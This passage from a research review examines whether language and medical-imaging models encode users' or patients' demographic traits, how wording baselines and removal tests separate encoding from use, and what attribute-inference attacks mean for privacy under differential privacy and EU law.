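- *Places.* The spelling of a place name predicts its position on the world map with an R² of 0.61, but probes on Llama-2 reach 0.88 to 0.91. Within New York City, spelling gives 0.33 and the probes 0.22 to 0.36, so they may only reflect borough names and street numbers.
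- *Truth.* Wording alone identifies true statements about which number is larger 97% to 99% of the time. When a classifier based on wording learns from those statements and then judges translations from Spanish, it falls to 49%, while the probes stay at 97%.
- *The board game Othello.* Someone who knew who placed each disc, but ignored all the later flips, would be right about 80% of squares. A linear probe for black, white or empty gets 74%. A probe for "mine", "theirs" or empty gets 99%, well above a floor of 81%.
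- *User attributes.* Here the wording accounts for nearly everything.

Chen and colleagues reported in 2024 that probes on Llama-2-Chat could predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They generated between 2,900 and 4,500 conversations per trait by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with a given trait. They applied one set of probes, for *reading*, after a prompt that asked the model about the user, and another set, for *control*, at the end of the user's message.

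Garg's baseline is a classifier that counts words, pairs of words and short strings of letters, without using a language model. The table gives the share of correct answers.

| Trait | Chance | Wording alone | Reading probe | Control probe | Wording, trained on GPT-3.5's users and tested on Llama's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.25 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Gender | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
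| Education | 0.33 | 0.97 | 0.96 | 0.93 | No data |
| Socioeconomic status | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

Every reading probe scores within the floor's margin of error, and every control probe scores below the floor. The floor is about as high when the classifier sees only the user's side of the conversation, so the clues are in what the pretend users wrote.

With so little headroom above the floor, the share recovered is almost meaningless. For gender it is 27%, but it ranges from zero to about 45% as the floor moves across its 95% interval (0.89 to 0.94), so Garg compares the raw scores here.

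These scores can't show whether the model has a picture of its user. Garg points out that they can't rule one out, because the conversations were written to reveal the trait, and a model with a perfect picture of its user would get the same scores. The test in the last column is better, because some of the clues are habits of whichever model played the user, and they stop working when the other model plays the user. If a gender probe stayed near 0.94 on that test, where wording alone scores only 0.76, that would be good evidence of something beyond wording.

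Real conversations contain fewer clues about users' traits, and probes do much worse on them. Neplenbroek and colleagues trained probes on Llama and Gemma models to distinguish two equally common groups of users, and the best F1 scores were around 0.70. They compared the probes with guessing, not with a classifier that uses only the wording of the text, so even these scores may reflect the users' wording.

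### Names and occupations

Another way to avoid the problem is to test a probe on clues that its training texts never contained. For *Linear socio-demographic representations emerge in Large Language Models from indirect cues*, Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) wrote 2,500 short dialogues in which users openly stated their gender, race and class, for instance that they were a woman, White and poor. Each dialogue also mentioned someone else with different traits, so a probe couldn't succeed just by spotting the word "rich". The dialogues covered all combinations of the three traits equally, so signs of class wouldn't help the gender probe predict gender.

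On these dialogues, the probes reached AUCs above 0.98 in three models and above 0.92 in a much smaller fourth. By Garg's standard, that proves little because the users state the answer. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti then applied the same probes to users who gave only a name or a job. In Magistral, a French model, the AUC was 0.989 for the gender usually associated with a first name and 0.984 for whether a surname is more common among Black or White Americans.

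For jobs, they compared the probes' average scores for 50 occupations with US labour statistics. The correlations are between rankings.

| Model | Gender score and share of women in the job | Class score and hourly wage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.87 | 0.40 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.82 | 0.70 |
| Magistral 24B | 0.79 | 0.43 |

A classifier that only counted words in the open statements would have little basis for scoring "nurse", so the baseline for this test should be close to chance. The models must have learned the link between nurses and women in their own training. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti could examine the training text of the fourth model, OLMo, and found a correlation of 0.80 between OLMo's gender scores for occupations and the share of women among the people the text describes in those jobs.

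But the result may show only that the model associates the word "nurse" with women, not that it has inferred the user's gender. A useful control is to have the user mention a neighbour who is a nurse. If the gender score moves just as far, the probe is responding to the word. The class scores also need a check for cross-trait inference, because jobs with more women often pay less and a model could rank wages partly by gender. A partial correlation controlling for gender would show how much of the class result remains.

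The indirect clues also affected advice. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti gave GPT-5 a note that the user played a certain sport and asked which of two jobs would suit the user better. When the sport was associated with men, GPT-5 chose the job stereotypically held by men 82.7% of the time. The figure for sports associated with women was 62.5%. The paper is unclear about whether this figure counts choices of men's or women's jobs, but the sport changed the advice on either reading. GPT-5 declined more than 98% of the time when asked openly for career advice "as a man" or "as a woman".

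### A seventeen-year-old who writes formally

Style is also a proxy. Formal writing suggests an older or more educated author, and a model may infer age from formality rather than from anything that depends on age. To tell which the model is using, a tester needs texts whose style doesn't match the author's identity.

*It's How You Ask* (2026) combines wording typical of men or women with a male or female name at the end of the message. Probes identified the type of wording 98.8% of the time but the gender of the name at most 71.7% of the time. They still identified the wording more than 97% of the time when all the names were of one gender. Wording was therefore a much stronger signal in the model than the user's name, and probes could detect it without any variation in the names' gender.

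*Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (Lee, 2026) tested six models on age, using three handwritten answers to the exam question "What is happiness? Are you happy?" A boy of 17 wrote the most formal and hesitant answer. A woman of 28 wrote that happiness comes from within, and a man of 45 wrote a casual answer about ice hockey tickets. The models had to match the answers to the labels "17, male", "28, female" and "45, male". In a separate version, they had to estimate the boy's age without labels. Lee counted an estimate as correct if it was within three years of his age or gave a range that included 17.

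| Model | All three answers matched correctly | Boy's answer matched correctly | Boy's age estimated correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 33 of 36 | 26% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 12 of 17 | 33% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 20 of 40 | 17% |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 8 of 42 | 0% |
| GPT-4o (2024) | 25% | 8 of 42 | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 4 of 42 | 0% |

The first column gives the share of individual answers that the models matched correctly. Guessing would give 33%. The three weakest models did no better than guessing, yet reported average confidence of 73% to 88%. The strong models did far worse without the labels, so part of their success came from ruling out the alternatives.

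The experiment has only three texts, so it can't measure how often models make this mistake. It also doesn't fully isolate age, because each label combines an age with a gender. When the three weakest models got the boy's answer wrong, they chose the woman 72 times out of 106. They may have taken the hesitant tone as female and inferred the wrong age from that. This is less likely to be the whole explanation because the same models never estimated his age correctly in the version without labels. A larger study could settle the question by having several writers of each age and gender answer once formally and once casually.

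Changing the instructions gave further evidence that style was responsible. When Lee added a sentence saying that writers may adapt their style to their audience, as a student does for a teacher, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy rose from 63% to 84%. The texts were the same, so the model must have treated their style differently. The three weakest models didn't improve.

Another change may have caused the kind of cross-trait inference that a tester is looking for. Claude Fable 5 fell from 94% to 69% when told that the answers came from "a community-college biology final", while describing them as a written survey made no difference. College students are usually adults, so the model may have used the writers' education to guess their ages, and misjudged the age of a boy who was younger than most of his classmates. Lee didn't test this explanation, but describing the same answers as a high-school exam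 would be an easy way to do so.

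## Judging the privacy risk

A model can help someone guess a person's age in two ways. It may reveal a correlation in the population, such as the one between age and degrees, which exposes even people whose data the developers never had. Or it may reveal something about particular records in its training data, which exposes only the people in those records. People can avoid the second risk by keeping their data out of the training set, but this doesn't protect them from the first, because the model would still learn the correlation from everyone else's data.

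### Telling the two apart

Francis and Wagner (2025), in *Towards Better Attribute Inference Vulnerability Measures*, give the example of someone who uses an anonymised dataset to guess construction workers' sex with 98% accuracy. This accuracy is not alarming, because 98% of construction workers are men. It should be compared with the accuracy of *imputation*, which means filling in a missing trait from other known facts about the person and from correlations in the population.

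A tester can separate population leakage from record leakage with two comparisons:

1. Take some people from the training data and similar people from outside it, and hide everyone's age.
2. Predict the ages by imputation, without the model.
3. Predict them again with the model's help.
4. Compare the results with and without the model, separately for people inside and outside the training data.

Suppose imputation alone gets the age group right for 62% of people, whether or not they are in the training data. With the model's help, it gets the age group right for 66% of people outside the training data and 71% of people in it. The model then adds four percentage points for everybody, which is population leakage, and another five for the people in its training data, which is record leakage.

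One can test another model instead of other people. *Uncovering Memorization in Timeseries Imputation models* (2026) compares the model under test with one of the same design trained on separate data. If the model under test is consistently better than the other at revealing a trait of people in its training set, it has probably memorised something about them.

A weak baseline can make a harmless model look dangerous. Francis and Wagner discuss a 2014 attack on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a blood thinner. The attack looked 22% more precise than guessing from how common each value of the trait was, but it was only 3% more precise than the same attack on patients outside the training data.

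### How much a model adds to imputation

In *Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?*, Jayaraman and Evans (2022) compared these attacks with imputation on a large scale. In one experiment, they trained a network on 50,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had. An attacker who knew everything about 10,000 of these patients except their ethnicity then had to pick the 100 most likely to be Hispanic. Random picks would be right 28% of the time, the share of patients who were Hispanic.

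The attacker also had some complete records of other patients to learn the correlations from. The table gives the share of the 100 picks that were right.

| What the attacker used | 5,000 complete records | 500 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imputation only | 62% | 39% | 24% |
| Imputation and the model's outputs | 60% | 42% | 33% |
| Imputation and the model's internal numbers | 64% | 51% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records gained nothing from the model, since the differences in the first column are within the margin of error. With 50 records, access to the model's internals doubled the success rate. Fifty records are too few to learn how ethnicity relates to the other facts in a hospital file, and the attacker got that information from the model.

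This still seems to be population leakage, which comes from what the model learns from similar patients, so deleting one patient's record can't remove it. Jayaraman and Evans found about 39 Hispanic patients whom imputation missed but the model's internals exposed. After they deleted those patients' records and retrained the network, about 23 of the 39 were still exposed, along with about 11 others who had not been before.

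Whether a model adds to the privacy risk depends on what outsiders already know. National statistics describe the relation between age and degrees, so an attacker learns little about it from a degree classifier. A model trained on a hospital's or a bank's private records may reveal correlations that nobody outside could have measured.

### Groups that are more exposed than the average

Averages can hide large differences between groups. Suppose that 90% of younger nurses and 30% of older ones have degrees. If the age groups are equal in size, the degree classifier from the running example would give the right age group for 68% of nurses, but for only 50% of people in a profession where everybody has a degree.

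*Disparate Privacy Vulnerability* (Kabir, Craig and Mehnaz, 2025) shows that an attacker can find the exposed groups without knowing anyone's true trait. To find groups whose marital status is easy to infer, the attacker submits each person's record twice, once as married and once as single, and compares the model's confidence. In groups where the confidence differs more between the two versions, marital status is usually more strongly correlated with the target.

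On US census records, the attack correctly predicted marital status for 62.6% of people overall and 73.3% of the most exposed 5%. Kabir and colleagues set the correlation in each state themselves, at values from zero to -0.5, so the experiment shows that the method finds exposed groups but doesn't show how unequal the exposure is in real data.

Their results on Adult, an older set of census records, are more informative because they left its correlations alone.

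| Share of correct guesses | Everyone | Most exposed tenth, by occupation | Most exposed tenth, by four traits together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack using the model | 70.0% | 81.6% | 86.7% |
| Imputation from data that match the training data | 74.5% | 81.5% | 77.9% |
| Imputation from data that don't match | 65.1% | 65.2% | 68.7% |

When the attacker chose people by occupation, good imputation did as well as the model, so the population correlation could account for that success rate. The model did almost nine points better than imputation when the attacker combined four traits, but each method selected its own tenth of the population, so some of that gap may come from attacking different people.

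Kabir and colleagues argue that the last row is the realistic baseline, since an outsider is unlikely to have data that match a company's private records. Francis and Wagner recommend nearly the opposite, a baseline that uses all the original data except the target person's own record. Which baseline to use depends on the question. Francis and Wagner's isolates what a person risks by being in the data, while Kabir and colleagues' weaker baseline measures how much a real attacker gains from the model's release. A report that gives only one should make clear which it is.

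### Strong encoding and exposed patients

In November 2026, Askari and Golnari used chest X-rays to test whether patients whose age or race is easy to read from a model are also easier to single out. They measured *membership inference*, an attack used to determine whether a particular patient was in the training data, rather than the patient's age, sex or race. Membership can itself be sensitive, for instance if everyone in the training data has the same disease.

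For each set-up, the researchers trained 200 disease-detecting output layers on a fixed representation, each on a random half of the patients. Each patient was in the training data for 100 of the layers and not for the other 100. If a patient's scores from the two sets of layers differed clearly, an attacker could tell whether that patient had been in the training data.

The representations encoded demographics strongly, most of all in RAD-DINO, where a linear layer could predict age with an AUC of 0.90 and sex with an AUC of nearly 1. Yet patients whose traits were easier to predict were no easier to identify as training patients. In CheXpert, all 72 correlations between the two were within 0.035 of zero. In a second collection, six of 28 tests could not rule out a correlation stronger than 0.1, but all six correlations were negative, so patients whose age was easier to predict were slightly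 harder to identify.

Askari and Golnari also removed the demographic information that a linear layer can extract. For RAD-DINO, this reduced the linear AUC for age from 0.87 to 0.51, on a slightly different measure from the one above. The membership attack on the more flexible output layers did no worse, with its AUC going from 0.907 to 0.913. However, a nonlinear layer could still predict sex almost perfectly, which weakens the evidence that the attack doesn't depend on demographic information.

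Training for longer made patients much easier to identify. With the same flexible output layer, the attack's AUC was 0.69 after five passes through the data and 0.91 after 30, although the output layer detected disease equally well in both cases. Patients with many findings or unusual scans also tended to be more exposed.

The encoded demographics remain a privacy risk despite these results, because anyone who obtains a patient's representation can infer the patient's age from it, whether or not the patient was in the training data. The results apply only to output layers trained on fixed representations, and retraining a whole network might expose patients differently.

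### Guessing the make-up of a training set

Some attacks infer a property of the whole training set, such as the share of women among a bank's customers. They mainly threaten whoever owns the data. Findings are mixed on whether a model reveals more about this share when sex is more strongly correlated with the target.

Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, tested four pairs of traits in photographs of celebrities. In the first pair, the model detects open mouths, and the attacker tries to tell whether wavy hair appears in half of the training photographs or in some other share. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time.

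| Target and trait | Correlation | Attack on the outputs | Attack on the model's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open mouth, wavy hair | about 0 | 62.1% | 86.1% |
| Smiling, female | 0.14 | 85.3% | 68.4% |
| Female, young | 0.28 | 86.3% | 81.2% |
| Open mouth, high cheekbones | 0.42 | 76.7% | 88.6% |

Neither attack improves steadily as the correlation grows. The attack on the weights did very well on the pair with almost no correlation, although Suri and colleagues suggest that there is a risk whenever the correlation isn't zero. In a separate test on X-rays of hands, they swapped the target and the trait, and the success rate of the attack on the outputs rose from 94.5% to 99.8%, even though the swap leaves the correlation unchanged. With so few pairs, differences between the traits could easily hide an effect of correlation.

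Zhang, Tople and Ohrimenko (2020), in *Leakage of Dataset Properties in Multi-Party Machine Learning*, avoided that problem by inventing a trait and controlling its correlations. The attacker had to tell whether a third or two thirds of another organisation's records had the trait. The attacker was right at least 74% of the time when the trait was correlated with the target, but did little better than chance in most of the tests when it wasn't.

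Real traits behaved differently from the invented one. In census records, gender was only weakly correlated with education, the target, but the attack still worked 81% of the time after Zhang and colleagues deleted the gender column. Gender was correlated with five of the other 11 columns, including occupation and working hours, while the invented trait affected only one. A trait that is weakly correlated with the target can therefore still leak if many inputs carry information about it.

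*A Comprehensive Analysis of Information Leakage in Deep Transfer Learning* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2020) seems to support the simple expectation that a trait leaks more when it is more strongly correlated with the target. Race had a correlation of -0.08 with the target, and the attack inferred it with an AUC of 0.59. For sex, the correlation was -0.21 and the AUC was 0.78. But two traits can't establish a trend. The attack also inferred individual people's traits from a shared representation, so it resembles a frozen-feature test more than a guess about a whole training set.

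### What differential privacy limits

*Differential privacy* is a mathematical limit on how much one person's record can change the result of a computation. Developers usually achieve it by adding random noise. A number called ε (epsilon) sets the limit. When ε is 1, adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any result by a factor of at most about 2.7. Many versions allow a tiny exception, called δ (delta).

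Differential privacy guarantees only that one person's taking part in a study makes little difference to the results. Cynthia Dwork, who helped introduce the idea, and Aaron Roth illustrate this limit in *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy* (2014). In their example, a medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and an insurer who knows that a certain man smokes raises his premium. The study has cost him money, but it would have reached the same conclusion without him. Differential privacy is not meant to hide the link between smoking and cancer, which the study set out to find.

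The same is true of age and degrees. If someone publishes the four counts behind the running example with noise added for an ε of 1, each count will typically be off by about one person. The count of 300 younger graduates might become 301, and the degree rates will stay very close to 60% and 30%. Anyone who learns a person's true degree status can still guess their age group correctly about 65% of the time.

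Jayaraman and Evans found that differential privacy did not make their attack less accurate in practice. They retrained their networks with an ε of 1 and repeated the attack on the internal numbers, without combining it with imputation. For an attacker with 5,000 complete hospital records, 49% of picks were right both before and after retraining. The noise did reduce the model's accuracy at its intended task, predicting procedures, from 46% to 30%. The attack worked about equally well on people inside and outside the training data, so there was little record leakage for differential privacy to prevent.

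### What a 59% guess is worth

Before the degree classifier is run, someone in the invented population has a 50% chance of being under 40. If the classifier outputs "degree", the chance rises to 280 out of 470, or 60%. If it outputs "no degree", the chance that the person is 40 or over is 310 out of 530, or 58%. Anyone who treated these age guesses as fact would be wrong about four times in ten.

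With a list of a million such people, however, a company that advertises a job only to those labelled "degree" would reach 280,000 people under 40 and 190,000 older ones. It would leave out 62% of the older people and 44% of the younger ones without being sure of anyone's age.

Combining weak guesses can also produce a more accurate one. If someone had 25 clues to a person's age, each right 59% of the time and with unrelated errors, a majority vote would be right about 82% of the time. If the clues depend only on education, combining them can't beat the 65% accuracy of guessing from the person's true degree status, because they reveal nothing more about age.

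An average accuracy of 59% may also include a few people whose age is almost certain. For example, guesses could be right 95% of the time for 100 people and 55% of the time for the other 900. Francis and Wagner describe how US Census Bureau researchers tried to infer people's race or ethnicity from published 2010 census tables, but assuming that everyone belonged to the largest group on their block worked better. The researchers then looked only at people outside their block's largest group. They could infer the race or ethnicity of 0.3% of the population with 95% precision, or roughly 900,000 people out of about 309 million. A privacy test should therefore report how accurate the most confident guesses are and how many people they cover.

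Researchers disagree about whether guessing someone's trait from a population correlation counts as a disclosure. Frank McSherry, a co-inventor of differential privacy, argued in 2016 that learning about people in general is just science. On this view, a privacy violation occurs only when a person's own data reveals something about them. Otherwise, the finding that smoking causes cancer would violate every smoker's privacy.

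Jayaraman and Evans accept this when the correlation is already public. When it isn't, they argue that releasing the model creates a real risk, and that people harmed by a correct guess don't care whether it came from their own record. They credit Graham Cormode with a similar point in 2011.

The first view helps decide what a data collector owes the people in a dataset, but it leaves out everyone else the model affects. It also makes less sense when a company passes on predictions about named people. The correlation between age and degrees may be public, but a recipient who didn't know whether someone has a degree learns something about that person from the classifier's output, and can use it to guess their age.

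### Inferred traits in EU law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identifiable person, which can include a guess about them, even a wrong one. Under its *purpose limitation* rule, an organisation that collects data for one purpose may not use them for an incompatible one. If a recruiter collects CVs to fill vacancies and later uses a degree classifier to sort applicants by likely age for an advertiser, the recruiter would have to justify the new purpose.

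The GDPR has stricter rules for *special categories* of data, which include health, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Organisations may process such data only if an exception applies, such as explicit consent. EU law also has a narrow exception for checking AI systems for bias. Age and education are not special categories, so only the ordinary rules apply to guesses about them.

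The EU Court of Justice has interpreted the special categories broadly:

- *A partner's name.* Lithuania's ethics commission published officials' declarations of interests online, including the names of their partners. In case C-184/20 (2022), the Court held that these were special-category data because a partner's name can reveal sexual orientation indirectly.
- *Visits to websites.* In a case about Meta, C-252/21 (2023), the Court held that data on visits to certain websites and apps can fall into a special category if they reveal a sensitive trait. It doesn't matter whether the information is correct or whether the company wanted it.
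- *Orders for medicines.* In C-21/23 (2024), the Court treated customers' online orders for non-prescription medicines as health data, even though the customer may be buying for someone else.

The last ruling matters most for proxy leakage, because it covers an inference that is only probable. But none of the three rulings sets a minimum probability, and all concern quite specific facts about a person. It is unclear whether a classifier's output becomes health data because it predicts illness slightly better than chance. If every weak proxy counted, a postcode might become special-category data, since postcodes often correlate with ethnic origin.

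In November 2025, the European Commission proposed the *Digital Omnibus*, which would amend the GDPR and several other digital laws (Rijo, 2026, *Explaining Digital Omnibus*). A leaked draft would have limited the special categories to data that reveal a trait *directly*, which would have undone much of the ruling on partners' names, but the Commission left this out of its published proposal. It did propose that data need not count as personal for an organisation that can't reasonably identify the person. That could matter for services that receive only a representation computed on a user's phone.

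In *Digital rulebook* (2026), the Council of the EU announced on 21 October that the member states had agreed on a negotiating position. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that they want to keep the existing definition of personal data and add standards for pseudonymised data. Negotiations with the European Parliament come next. On 17 November, an article listed on the German news page *Digitaler Omnibus* still described the GDPR changes as planned, so the existing text and the Court's broad reading of it apply for now.

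## Telling whether the model uses the attribute it encodes

If a tester can read people's age from a degree classifier's representation, the representation is a privacy risk. Age may still have no effect on who gets the label "degree", because information about age can cancel out in the final layer's weighted sum.

Suppose the representation consists of two numbers. Among graduates, the younger people average 3 and 1, and the older people average 1 and 3. A new output layer can tell the two groups apart by subtracting the second number from the first. If the degree classifier adds the numbers, both groups have an average score of 4. If it instead weights them by 1.2 and 0.8, the younger graduates average 4.4 and the older ones 3.6. The frozen-feature test gives the same result for both classifiers, although only the second gives younger graduates a higher average score.

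### Three ways two tasks can be related

Glocker and colleagues distinguish three cases, using the coloured shapes from their earlier example:

- *Separate features.* One feature determines the colour and another the shape. A network trained to sort by colour needs only the first, so a new output layer can't read the shape from it.
- *Shared features with different weights.* Both tasks need both features but combine them differently, as in the earlier example of a sum and a difference.
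- *Shared outputs.* Colour and shape go together so closely that an answer about one is also an answer about the other.

A failed frozen-feature test suggests separate features, but a successful one, however high the score, is consistent with either shared outputs or shared features with different weights. The degree classifier with equal weights is an example of the second case. The one with weights of 1.2 and 0.8 falls between the two, as many real models probably do, so a tester also needs to know how much the attribute affects the output.

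### Comparing similar patients

One way to look for an effect is to compare error rates between groups. Glocker and colleagues did this for networks that detect disease in chest X-rays. They set the decision threshold so that the false positive rate across all patients was 20%. For the label "no finding", a false positive is an ill patient whom the network calls healthy. On the CheXpert collection, the false positive rate for this label was 23% for Black patients and 20% for White patients.

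That could mean the network uses race. But the Black patients in the test data were also about seven years younger on average, and fewer of them had pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs). Glocker and colleagues therefore resampled the test scans to make the racial groups equal in size and similar in age and disease rates.

| | White | Asian | Black |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No finding", false positive rate: original test set | 20% | 20% | 23% |
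| "No finding", false positive rate: resampled | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Pleural effusion, true positive rate: original test set | 77% | 78% | 71% |
| Pleural effusion, true positive rate: resampled | 78% | 80% | 72% |

The difference for "no finding" disappeared after resampling, so it probably came from the make-up of the groups. The false positive rate for "no finding" depends only on the patients who are ill, so changing the share of healthy patients can't by itself change it. The ill patients' ages or mix of diseases must have mattered. Age is plausible because younger patients clustered with the "no finding" cases in plots of the network's representation. The resampling is therefore evidence against the use of race here, but it doesn't rule out the use of age.

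For pleural effusion, the network still missed more cases among Black patients. Race is only one possible reason. For instance, if doctors had misdiagnosed some groups more often than others, the labels would be wrong in a way that resampling can't correct.

### Training for race and disease together

Glocker and colleagues also trained one network to predict disease, sex and race at the same time. On CheXpert, its AUC was 0.86 for both "no finding" and pleural effusion, compared with 0.87 for the ordinary network. If information about race helped to detect disease, the network trained on all three should have scored higher.

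The average AUC for reading race was about 0.17 lower from the ordinary network than from the joint one, and for sex it was about 0.07 lower. The race result is evidence against the possibility that the ordinary network was already using race and the race labels added nothing, because race should then have been about as easy to read from either network.

They then looked for the directions in which the joint network's internal numbers varied most. Sex accounted for most of the variation in the first direction, disease was clearest in the second, and race appeared mainly in the third and fourth. These directions are at right angles to each other, which fits shared features with different weights. This is suggestive at best, because an output layer can weight several directions at once. In statistical tests, Black and White patients' scores for pleural effusion also had different distributions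 in both networks, even in the resampled data.

### Removing the attribute

A more direct approach is to remove the attribute from the representation and see whether the output changes. For language models this is called *amnesic probing*, which Elazar and colleagues proposed in 2021. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) lists the method's four questions: whether the model contains the information, whether it performs worse without it, whether its performance drops more than when the tester removes the same amount of random information, and whether adding the information back restores its performance.

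In the two-number example, removing the difference between the numbers turns both (3, 1) and (1, 3) into (2, 2). The classifier with equal weights still gives every group an average score of 4. The classifier with unequal weights gave averages of 4.4 and 3.6 before the change and now gives 4 for every group, so age had been affecting its scores.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes another test of use, *activation patching*, in which the tester replaces the relevant part of one input's representation with the same part of another's. If an older graduate's score rises when the model calculates it with a younger graduate's age component, the output depends on that component.

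In *Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) applied removal to 24 patient characteristics in the frozen representations of six image models. They subtracted the part of the representation that a linear formula could predict from the characteristic, trained a new classifier for each of ten X-ray findings, and measured how far its AUC fell.

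How easily the researchers could read a characteristic was only weakly related to how much removing it lowered the model's performance. They could read sex with an AUC of 0.94, but removing it lowered performance by less than 0.001. For race, as Black or White, the AUC was 0.83 and the drop was 0.0015. Heart failure was harder to read, with an AUC of 0.77, but removing it caused the largest drop, 0.018. The size of the drop depended more on how strongly the characteristic was associated with the finding in the patient records, which accounted for about half of the variation. Age was both easy to read and related to many findings, and removing it lowered performance by 0.012.

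These small drops in performance don't prove that the original classifiers made no use of race. Kim and colleagues trained a new classifier after each removal, so they measured how well a classifier can predict without the characteristic. A classifier that had relied on race might do just as well after retraining without it, by giving more weight to other signs of disease. The removal was also incomplete, because a more flexible layer could still predict race with an AUC of 0.91. And where removal does reduce performance, the classifier may have been using something correlated with the characteristic, such as an enlarged heart in older patients.

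Removing race also barely reduced the performance gap between racial groups. The difference in AUC for detecting findings between the best and worst of four groups was 0.071 before the removal and 0.070 after it.

Askari and Golnari got a different result when they erased linearly readable age, sex and race together. They measured how often a classifier called ill patients healthy. With BiomedCLIP, a biomedical image model, this rate was 16.7 percentage points higher for patients under 40 than for the largest age group, and the erasure reduced the gap to 5.4 points. With RAD-DINO, the gap fell from 13.6 to 10.1 points. The erasure also lowered the AUC for disease by 0.01 to 0.02. The gap between Black and White patients shrank with BiomedCLIP too, but the margin of error was too wide to establish an effect.

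### Shortcut testing

Removal compares a model with and without an attribute. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, varied the amount of age information gradually instead. They were looking for *shortcut learning*, which they define as an effect of an attribute that makes a model less fair without making it considerably more accurate. This is narrower than use, since age can be a legitimate clue to disease. Their main test was on networks that detect pleural effusion:

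1. Add a second output to the network, which predicts the patient's age from the same representation.
2. Multiply this output's training signal by a chosen factor. A positive factor pushes the network to encode age more strongly. A negative one reverses the signal and pushes it to make age harder to read. Zero gives an ordinary disease network.
3. Train a network for each of 25 factors, five times each from different random starting points, to get 125 networks.
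4. Run the frozen-feature test for age on each network, and record the average error in years.
5. Measure how much each network's true and false positive rates change with the patient's age.
6. Discard networks whose AUC for disease is below 0.8, and calculate the rank correlation between the age error and the unevenness of the error rates.

Always guessing the average age gave an error of 13.6 years, and a network trained only to predict age had an error of 6.4 years. Predicting age from the ordinary effusion networks gave an error of about 11.8 years, so they encoded some age information but far less than the X-rays contain.

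Brown and colleagues ran the test on the original data and on two altered versions. In one, they strengthened the correlation between age and effusion by dropping mostly older patients without effusion and younger patients with it. In the other, the balanced version, patients with and without effusion had roughly the same ages.

| Training data | Average age difference between patients with and without effusion | Rank correlation between age error and unevenness |
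|---|---|---|
| Original | 3.1 years | -0.224 |
| Correlation strengthened | 11.2 years | -0.668 |
| Balanced | Close to zero | 0.116 (not significant) |

A large age error means that the network encodes little about age. A negative correlation therefore means that networks encoding more about age treated different ages less evenly, which is the sign of a shortcut.

Strengthening the correlation also made the ordinary networks encode age better, with the error falling from 11.8 to 9.2 years, but encoding still wasn't a reliable substitute for use. Brown and colleagues compared networks from the two altered datasets that encoded age equally well, with errors between 8.5 and 9.5 years. The performance gap per decade of age averaged 1.6% for networks trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the strengthened correlation. So a tester who knew only that the age error was nine years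 couldn't tell whether a network's performance was almost perfectly even across ages or very uneven.

These percentages come from the slopes of logistic curves, so they describe changes in odds. If a network detects 80% of cases at one age, the odds of detection are 4 to 1. A 47% rise over ten years of age makes them 5.9 to 1, which means the network detects about 85% of cases. A 1.6% rise would make almost no difference.

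The result for the original data is much weaker evidence than the result for the strengthened correlation. Removing age information from a network can also damage its ability to detect disease, and a less accurate network may have more even error rates across ages just because it makes more mistakes with everybody. A network that guesses at random, for example, has the same error rates at every age. On the original data, the fairer networks were less accurate overall. With the strengthened correlation, reversing the age signal roughly halved the unevenness and reduced accuracy only slightly, so the improvement is hard to attribute to lower accuracy.

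Brown and colleagues also tested race in networks that detect an enlarged heart. They measured encoding by the AUC for race, so here a shortcut appears as a positive correlation. They found a correlation of 0.469. Some of the fairer networks were as accurate as the original.

Their last example is a network that recognises skin conditions. Varying how strongly it encoded age produced no significant change in fairness (a correlation of -0.177), although the network had seemed to be using age as a shortcut. It encoded age strongly, patients with acne were 18.6 years younger on average than other patients, and it was much worse at detecting acne in older people. Acne may look different in older patients, or the training data may have contained too few of them, and neither problem would go away if the network encoded age less strongly.

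With about 100 networks in each comparison, the correlations of -0.177 for acne and -0.224 for the original effusion data are too close to tell apart, although only the second is statistically significant. The acne test therefore doesn't rule out a weak shortcut, but it makes a strong one unlikely, provided that the networks covered a wide range of age encoding, which the method requires.

### Does stronger encoding go with larger gaps?

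Brown and colleagues concluded that encoding is a poor guide to unfairness. Yang, Zhang and colleagues seem to say the opposite in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (2024). They trained 3,456 networks on MIMIC-CXR, a collection of chest X-rays from Boston. They then compared how well they could read an attribute from each network with how much its error rates differed between two groups.

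Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly had larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age and "no finding", 0.71 for race and pleural effusion, and 0.59 for sex and a collapsed lung. Yang and colleagues note that a network may encode an attribute without using it, but they take these correlations as a sign that the networks use demographic shortcuts.

The two papers are compatible on this point. Yang and colleagues found a link between encoding and unevenness among networks trained for the same task on the same data, and so did Brown and colleagues. The link did not hold when Brown and colleagues compared networks trained on different data. An age AUC of 0.80 may therefore be a warning sign if last month's version of the same classifier had 0.70, but it is little help in comparing that classifier with one trained elsewhere.

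The correlations alone don't show that encoding causes the gaps, because the networks differed in their training settings, and a setting that strengthens encoding could widen the gap in some other way. Training methods that suppress demographic information provide better evidence. They narrowed the gaps on data from the same hospital with little loss of overall AUC. Yang and colleagues also tried several rules for choosing a network to use at other hospitals. Choosing the network from which the attribute was hardest to read gave smaller gaps there, on average, than choosing the one with the smallest gap at the original hospital.

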